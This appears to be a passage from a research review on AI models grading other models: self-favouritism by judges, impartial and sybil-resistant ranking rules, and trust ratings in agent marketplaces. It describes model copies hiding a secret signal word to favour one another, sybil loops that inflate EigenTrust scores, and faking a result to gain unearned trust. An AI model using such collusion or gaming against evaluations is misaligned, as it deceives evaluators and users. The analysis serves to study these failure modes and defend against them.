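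The table shows how many of the 36 pairs of systems each judge ordered differently from the voters. The third column shows how much more each judge favoured its own company's systems than the voters did, beyond any extra favour it showed other companies' systems. The last column applies Awuni and colleagues' method to the published figures, comparing each judge's support for its own company with the support that company received from other companies' judges.

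| Judge | Pairs ordered differently | Lean compared with voters, in points | Lean compared with other companies' judges, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | +17 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | +13 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | −14 | −17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | −4 | −13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | +19 | +11 |

By Han and Kim's measure, three of the five judges favor their own company, one disfavors it, and Luna shows no clear preference. In the last column, only Flash-Lite still clearly favors its own. Opus and Sonnet's preference for Anthropic's systems nearly disappears there because Luna, an OpenAI model, favored those systems more than either of them did. That comparison is fragile because it relies on only two outside judges, Luna and Flash-Lite, which disagreed sharply about Anthropic's systems.

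Favouritism doesn't necessarily ruin a ranking. Flash-Lite favoured its own company the most and still tied for the closest match to the voters, who put that company's Gemini 2.5 Pro first anyway. Matching the voters also doesn't make a ranking right, since the larger Claude models may have given more weight to correctness than the public did.

Evaluators often check a result by repeating the evaluation with another company's judge. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs of systems for which the voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 and made the same mistake on the other, so requiring them to agree added nothing. Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and matched the voters on only seven, possibly because it ran with its reasoning turned off. Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree left only eight pairs with a conclusion, seven of which matched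 the voters. Comparing two judges can therefore show that one is unreliable.

Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, published an analysis in September 2026. According to Han and Kim's summary, twelve models judged 1,460 pairs of answers, including some they had written themselves, and most favored their own answers and those of sibling models. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

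In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026), models trained to have different characters graded the same stories. The judge's character changed the grades, but judges only slightly favored stories by models that shared their character or family.

### Bias and strategy

A biased judge's grades depend on its tastes, while a strategic judge chooses grades for their effect on the ranking. Both can place a model's relatives too high, but the two problems need different remedies. An impartial rule removes a judge's reason to grade strategically for its own benefit, but it doesn't correct for the judge's tastes.

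AI models can favour models from their own company even when they have no stake in the result. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven AI players with anonymous names talk in private, make speeches and vote one another out over five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists. This last vote is impartial in the sense that it can't affect the voters' own chances of winning. From 999 games with 49 models, Murphy analysed the final votes in those whose finalists came from different companies. Voters from a finalist's company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support that finalist than other voters were.

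The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models, 10.4 for Google's, 7.5 for xAI's and 3.7 for Anthropic's, but the last three could not be distinguished from zero. Since the names were hidden and the voters had nothing left to win, a shared taste in arguments or style of play is a more natural explanation than strategy. But the vote followed a game of alliances and betrayals, so it may not be a good guide to how models grade ordinary answers.

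Agents-as-Peers also gives little reason to suspect that the judges graded strategically. Its instructions told them to grade answers for a benchmark and not to guess who wrote them. The instructions didn't mention that the judges were competing. Margalit and colleagues describe their models as evaluators following a prompt, not as strategic players. They expect impartial rules to become more important if developers train or prompt models to do well on peer-graded leaderboards. Such training could reward a model for marking down its rivals even if nobody told it to.

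These studies can't establish whether models grade strategically without being told to, because none of them varied what a judge stood to gain. A direct test would have models grade the same answers twice, once when the grades affect their own rank and once when they can't. A strategic judge should give its closest rivals lower grades in the first case. A judge that merely prefers its own style should give about the same grades in both.

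### Judges with friends and enemies

Impartiality as defined so far only prevents agents from influencing their own position, so a model could still help its relatives. Bloch and colleagues consider agents who most want to be selected themselves, would next prefer a friend, and least want an enemy. The organizer wants to select someone who qualifies, such as someone who needs a grant, but only the agents know who does.

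A truthful method exists if the organizer knows which agents are neutral toward each other. Only neutral judges decide whether an agent qualifies, and one objection from them excludes the agent. The organizer then draws a winner from those who pass. As long as every two agents have at least one judge who is neutral toward both, the method is certain to select someone who qualifies, if anyone does.

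Without such judges, the method can select an unqualified agent, or nobody even when someone qualifies. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are neutral toward each other, agent 3 is neutral toward nobody, and only agent 1 qualifies. Agent 1 truthfully excludes agent 2, but nobody may object to agent 3. Agents 1 and 3 then each have a one-third chance of being selected, and there is a one-third chance that nobody is selected.

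If models are partial only to their own families, three families are enough, because any two models then have a judge related to neither. But the method assumes that judges know the truth. AI judges can be wrong, and one mistaken objection would exclude a good model.

Splitting the models into two groups can also protect the ranking from favouritism within families, if each family stays together. Each model then grades only the other group, so it can't change a relative's place. However, if a family has several of the best models, they have to compete with one another for the top places.

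Both methods require knowing who favors whom, and company names don't reliably show this. In Han and Kim's study, Haiku marked down its own company's systems and Luna favored a competitor's. Bloch and colleagues proved that if the organizer doesn't know the relationships, no truthful method can guarantee a qualified winner. They compare two fallbacks, one that lets a randomly chosen agent decide and one that limits the choice to two agents. Both do better than picking a winner at random, and the first does at least as well as the second when every agent has two or more friends.

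## What changes when new models or copies can be entered?

A model that joins a peer-graded ranking also grades the others, so it can change the order of the models already there. Tennenholtz thought it should be able to, since a newcomer's endorsements are new evidence. But a newcomer may be a copy of a model that already has a vote, and its developer may have entered it to gain an extra one.

### Honest newcomers

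Chang and colleagues ran EigenBench on four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek v3) and then added one or both of two Claude models. They rescaled the scores so that the original four always shared the same total trust. Grok 4 started ahead of GPT 4.1 and ended behind it.

| Models in the test | Grok 4 | GPT 4.1 | Grok 4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 1501 | 1482 | 19 |
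| With Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1499 | 1484 | 15 |
| With Claude 4 Sonnet | 1486 | 1477 | 9 |
| With both | 1478 | 1487 | −9 |

The reversal may not be real. The published scores for this test have no margins of error, and the lead moved by only 28 points in total. Chang and colleagues report a separate run with the original four models and Claude 4 Sonnet, using the same constitution. GPT 4.1 led Grok 4 by 10 points in that run, whereas Grok 4 leads by 9 in the table. Unless the two runs used different kinds of questions, the same measurement differed by 19 points between them.

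The choice of questions matters much more than the newcomers do. With those same five models, Grok 4 led GPT 4.1 by 60 points on a set of moral dilemmas and by 156 on prompts that volunteers had written for chatbots.

Grok 4's score fell with each addition, which is weak evidence that the Claude models had some effect. A better test would fit the scores twice to the same answers and verdicts, once with the Claude models and once without. More data would help too. In a run with 37 models, quadrupling the sample size roughly halved the gap between scores from two separate samples.

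### What a copy does

How a new model can change the order of the existing ones depends on the pooling rule. If the rule averages scores, as in Agents-as-Peers, the new model affects the order of two existing models only through the grades it gives them. In EigenBench, each judge divides one unit of trust among the models, so a new model also reduces the trust left for the others, most of all with the judges that rate it highest.

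Entering a copy of a model shows both effects. Suppose models x and y judge themselves and each other, and each rates answers in its own style twice as high as answers in the other's. Each gives itself two-thirds of its trust and the other one-third, so they tie. Now x's developer enters an exact copy of x.

| Judge | To x | To the copy | To y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The copy | 40% | 40% | 20% |
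| y | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Average if the copy doesn't judge | 32.5% | 32.5% | 35% |
| Average if the copy judges too | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The copy splits the support of judges that favor the style it shares with x, but its own vote as a judge helps x more than the split hurts it. EigenTrust widens the gap slightly, giving x and its copy 35.7% each and y 28.6%. A company that enters several versions of one model may get the same advantage without intending to, and the versions' shared errors make their extra votes weaker evidence.

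Copies can also collude. EigenBench hides the names of the models, but a developer could still train a model to put a secret signal in its answers and to prefer any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues simulated this with GPT 4.1 Mini. They started with three ordinary personas (neutral, corporate and Taoist), then added as many as five copies of a persona instructed to use the word "plebeian" and to favor answers that used it.

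The colluding copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew. The other three personas' scores barely changed, even when the copies outnumbered them. But the researchers fixed the average of those three scores, so this shows only that the three kept their positions relative to one another, not that the copies did them no harm.

The copies didn't always follow the instruction to prefer their own kind. Chang and colleagues expect that with a more forceful prompt, the copies would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

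Under EigenTrust they wouldn't need a majority. Suppose two copies give each other and themselves 90% of their trust, and three honest judges treat all five models alike, which gives the copies 40%. If g is the copies' share of all trust, then

g = 0.9g + 0.4(1 − g)

and g is 0.8. Each copy gets 40%, and each honest model gets less than 7%. A plain average would give each copy 30%. Even if the honest judges disliked the odd word and gave the two copies only 10% between them, EigenTrust would give the copies half of all trust and the top two places.

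### Why rules that ignore names can't stop copies

A sybil is an extra identity that an agent creates to raise its standing. A rule is sybilproof if no agent can gain this way. A symmetric rule depends only on the pattern of endorsements, so if two agents swap names, they swap places in the ranking. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric rule is sybilproof.

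Suppose agent x ranks last among twelve. It creates twelve sybils and has them endorse one another in the same pattern as the twelve real agents. Each real agent now has a twin in the same position, and a symmetric rule must rank the two equally. The top real agent therefore ties with its twin, so x now controls an identity that shares first place, without needing endorsements from anyone else. A symmetric rule can prevent this only by always ranking everyone equally.

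The theorem covers approval voting, PageRank, and any version of EigenTrust that gives no agent a special role. It matters less when every AI model grades every other, because the real models grade the sybils too. A sybil can then match the top model's position only if its answers earn the same grades from the real models, in which case it arguably deserves the tie. The sybils' votes are the greater danger there, as in the example with two copies.

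The construction also assumes that new identities can be created at will. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites an older result that sybil attacks are practically impossible to prevent unless a central authority vouches for identities. The organizer of an AI leaderboard can act as that authority by deciding who enters, but may not know that two models with different names are slightly different versions of the same one.

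### Does a trusted starting point make EigenTrust sybilproof?

A rule can escape the theorem by treating some agents differently from the rest. One way is to choose a trusted starting point, meaning a judge, person or set of scores that the organizer trusts in advance and from which trust spreads to the others. Kamvar and colleagues proposed this for EigenTrust. In each round, a fixed fraction r of all trust goes back to the trusted agents, and the rest follows the trust matrix as before:

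t_j = (1 − r) Σ_i t_i C_ij + r p_j

Here p_j is agent j's share of the starting trust, and r is the restart chance, like the chance of a random jump in PageRank.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) uses this version of EigenTrust in a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Agents vote on what to include, and their votes are weighted partly in proportion to their EigenTrust scores. Johnson states that EigenTrust with trusted starting points is sybilproof because links from outside a group of sybils limit how much trust the group can have.

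That argument limits the group's total, but an agent can still raise its own score. Suppose agent x isn't a trusted agent and receives an amount I of trust from others, after the deduction for restarts. If x passes all its trust to others and none of it comes back, its score is I. Now x creates one sybil. It gives the sybil all its trust, and the sybil gives everything back. With a 15% restart chance, the two scores satisfy

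t_x = I + 0.85 t_s,  t_s = 0.85 t_x

so t_x = I / (1 − 0.85²), which is 3.6 times I. The pair's total is I / 0.15, or 6.7 times I. No number of sybils can push the total above that, so Johnson is right that it has a limit. But x's own score has more than tripled, which a sybilproof rule wouldn't allow. (The gain is smaller if some of the trust that x used to give away came back to it.)

On EigenBench's scale, multiplying a score by 3.6 adds 223 points. The best and worst of the eight models in the kindness test were only 116 points apart.

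*Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007) found the same weakness in simulations of an online market with a trusted starting set. Each attacker exchanged endorsements with its own sybils. One sybil raised the attacker's score measurably, and 50 sybils more than doubled it, averaged over 100 attackers. More sybils helped because the attackers had also endorsed real users, and each new sybil left a smaller share of the attacker's trust for those users.

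Cheng and Friedman's theorem on symmetric rules doesn't apply to EigenTrust, because an agent that swaps names with a trusted one gains the trusted one's privileges. Traupman attributes EigenTrust's failure to the theorem, arguing that the rule is symmetric because its starting set is the same for every user. The loop between x and its sybil shows the failure directly. Prost also lists EigenTrust as limited by its trusted peers but not sybilproof.

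As further defenses, Johnson's protocol starts new agents at a minimum voting weight and doesn't let them review until they have a track record. Johnson acknowledges that this may not be enough when AI agents can create thousands of identities at almost no cost, because many minimum weights can add up to more than the established agents' weight. The protocol's simulations don't test this, since they use a fixed population of 100 agents, none of which creates extra identities.

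Raising the restart chance reduces how much the loop can increase x's score. At a 50% chance, the loop multiplies the score by at most 1.33. But half of all trust then comes directly from the starting point in every round, so the agents' opinions of one another matter much less.

EigenBench's option of mixing in human judgments works in the same way. Suppose two copies trust only each other, while three honest models and the human judges trust all five models equally. The copies end up with all the trust if human judgments are left out, and with 77% of it if human judgments get a weight of 20%.

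### Rankings from one agent's point of view

Some rules with a trusted starting point really are sybilproof. Altman and Tennenholtz (2010), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Personalized Ranking Systems*, studied rules that produce a separate ranking for each agent, which they call the source. They asked for four properties:

- The source ranks itself first.
- Agents with better endorsers rank higher, in one of several strengths of transitivity.
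- Ranked independence holds for every agent that a chain of endorsements connects to the source, apart from the source itself.
- No agent can improve its position by changing its endorsements or creating sybils.

The last property includes impartiality, whatever value an agent puts on each place.

Ranking agents by their distance from the source satisfies all four conditions if the transitivity condition is strong quasi-transitivity, the weak form that recursive in-degree also satisfies. An agent's distance is the number of endorsements in the shortest chain from the source to that agent. If source s endorses a and b, a endorses c, and b endorses c and d, then s ranks first, a and b tie for second, and c and d tie for last.

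d gains nothing by creating a hundred sybils that endorse it. The sybils can only be reached through d, so they can't be part of a shorter chain to d. They also can't lower the rank of anyone at least as close to the source as d, because the shortest chains to those agents don't pass through d or its sybils. For the same reason, d gains nothing by changing its endorsements.

The rule satisfies ranked independence because distance depends only on an agent's closest endorser. It violates strong transitivity for the same reason. Agent c has the same endorser as d plus another one, but they tie.

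The postulates were much harder to combine in a single ranking for everyone. If such a ranking starts with all agents tied, it can't be impartial and meet even two of the mild conditions from Altman and Tennenholtz's earlier work, unless it ignores endorsements. The distance rule meets two of those conditions for everyone except the source, whose first place is fixed in advance.

An organizer could choose one trusted judge as the source and publish the resulting ranking. The main problem would be ties. Altman and Tennenholtz point out that in a typical social network, a huge number of people are two or three steps from the source. In full peer grading, where every model grades every other, all the candidates are one step from the source and tie. The organizer would have to count only very good grades as endorsements, and the choice of cutoff would affect the ranking.

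Breaking the ties isn't easy either. Altman and Tennenholtz propose α-Rank, which ranks agents by distance and breaks ties by adding up their endorsers' values. It satisfies strong transitivity but not ranked independence, and agents can manipulate it, including by creating sybils. Personalized PageRank, in which every restart returns to the source, isn't sybilproof at any restart probability, and it guarantees the source first place only if that probability is above one-half.

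### Marketplaces for AI agents

Sybils are a practical problem in markets where AI agents buy online services by themselves. Anyone can list a service, and a seller can create fake customers cheaply. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating sellers from records of past payments. Its data cover 66.1 million payments over 157 days on x402, the largest such market. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

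Anduin rates sellers from the point of view of one buyer. It starts with sellers the buyer has already paid, then finds their other customers and the new sellers those customers have paid. Each payment works like a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid, and a new seller's rating is the most that can flow from the buyer to that seller.

Suppose the buyer has paid a familiar seller $4. One other customer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, and a second customer has paid each of them $1. The new seller's rating is 4, because it is limited to the $4 the buyer has paid. Amplified flow, the version that Ramji and colleagues prefer, counts the buyer's $4 once for each of the two customers, which raises the limit and the rating to 8.

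A dishonest seller can create fake customers and have them pay it large sums. This costs only transaction fees, since the money stays with the seller. But to raise the seller's rating, the fake customers must also pay sellers that the buyer already uses, and the dishonest seller doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that a seller without honest customers can't get a rating higher than the amount it spends on these payments to other sellers, however many fake customers it creates.

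They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later paid a new seller. The table shows how often each method put that seller first on the buyer's list, and what it would cost a dishonest seller to reach first place or the top 25 on all 813 lists.

| Rating method | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Customers shared with the buyer's sellers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
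| Amount those shared customers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicts purchases about as well as counting shared customers, but faking first place costs 23 times as much. It takes $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers spent in total. Targeting an individual buyer can be much cheaper. Reaching first place for the largest buyer costs $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

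The guarantee also assumes that the dishonest seller doesn't control any seller the buyer already uses. A patient attacker could break this assumption by offering a cheap service that works, waiting for the buyer to adopt it, and then using it to promote a bad one.

Plain flow has a stronger guarantee, since no seller's rating can exceed what the buyer has spent. But it produced ties for 78% of buyers, which helps explain why it so rarely put the right seller first.

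Anduin gives up some coverage in return for its protection. With 90 days of payment records, its list included the seller a buyer chose next 90.7% of the time. With 15 days, the figure was 70.5%. These figures come from buyers with a history who went on to pay an established seller. A buyer who has never paid anyone gets no ratings, and a new seller has no rating until a customer of some familiar seller pays it. The evidence also comes from a small group, because most of the market's 136,646 buyers in that 90-day period didn't buy anything in the next 30 days.

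Anduin also doesn't produce a neutral ranking. Two buyers with different histories can get different lists, and neither list is the correct one. That suits an agent choosing a seller but wouldn't suit a public leaderboard. Payments also differ from grades as evidence, because they show that someone bought a service but not that it was good.

MagMell, a system Prost designed for scientific publishing, ranks authors by the weakest of several signals, so faking one of them isn't enough. In simulations, large networks of fake identities lost rank, but honest authors' ranks matched the quality of their work less closely.

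*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies another way for an agent to gain trust it hasn't earned. A platform that assigns tasks to AI agents may want to rate them separately for each skill, because the best agent for phone tasks may not be the best for payments. When an agent has little record in one skill, the platform can borrow evidence from related skills. In the paper's tests, an attacker with a perfect record in an easy skill and none in the target skill could take over the target tasks after faking a single result. The average shortfall in competence rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with always using the best agent.

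The defense that worked best was to borrow nothing from other skills when an agent has no record in the target skill. An attacker can still get past it by first obtaining some results in that skill, so it only limits the damage. A good agent trying a skill for the first time also gets no credit for what it has done elsewhere.
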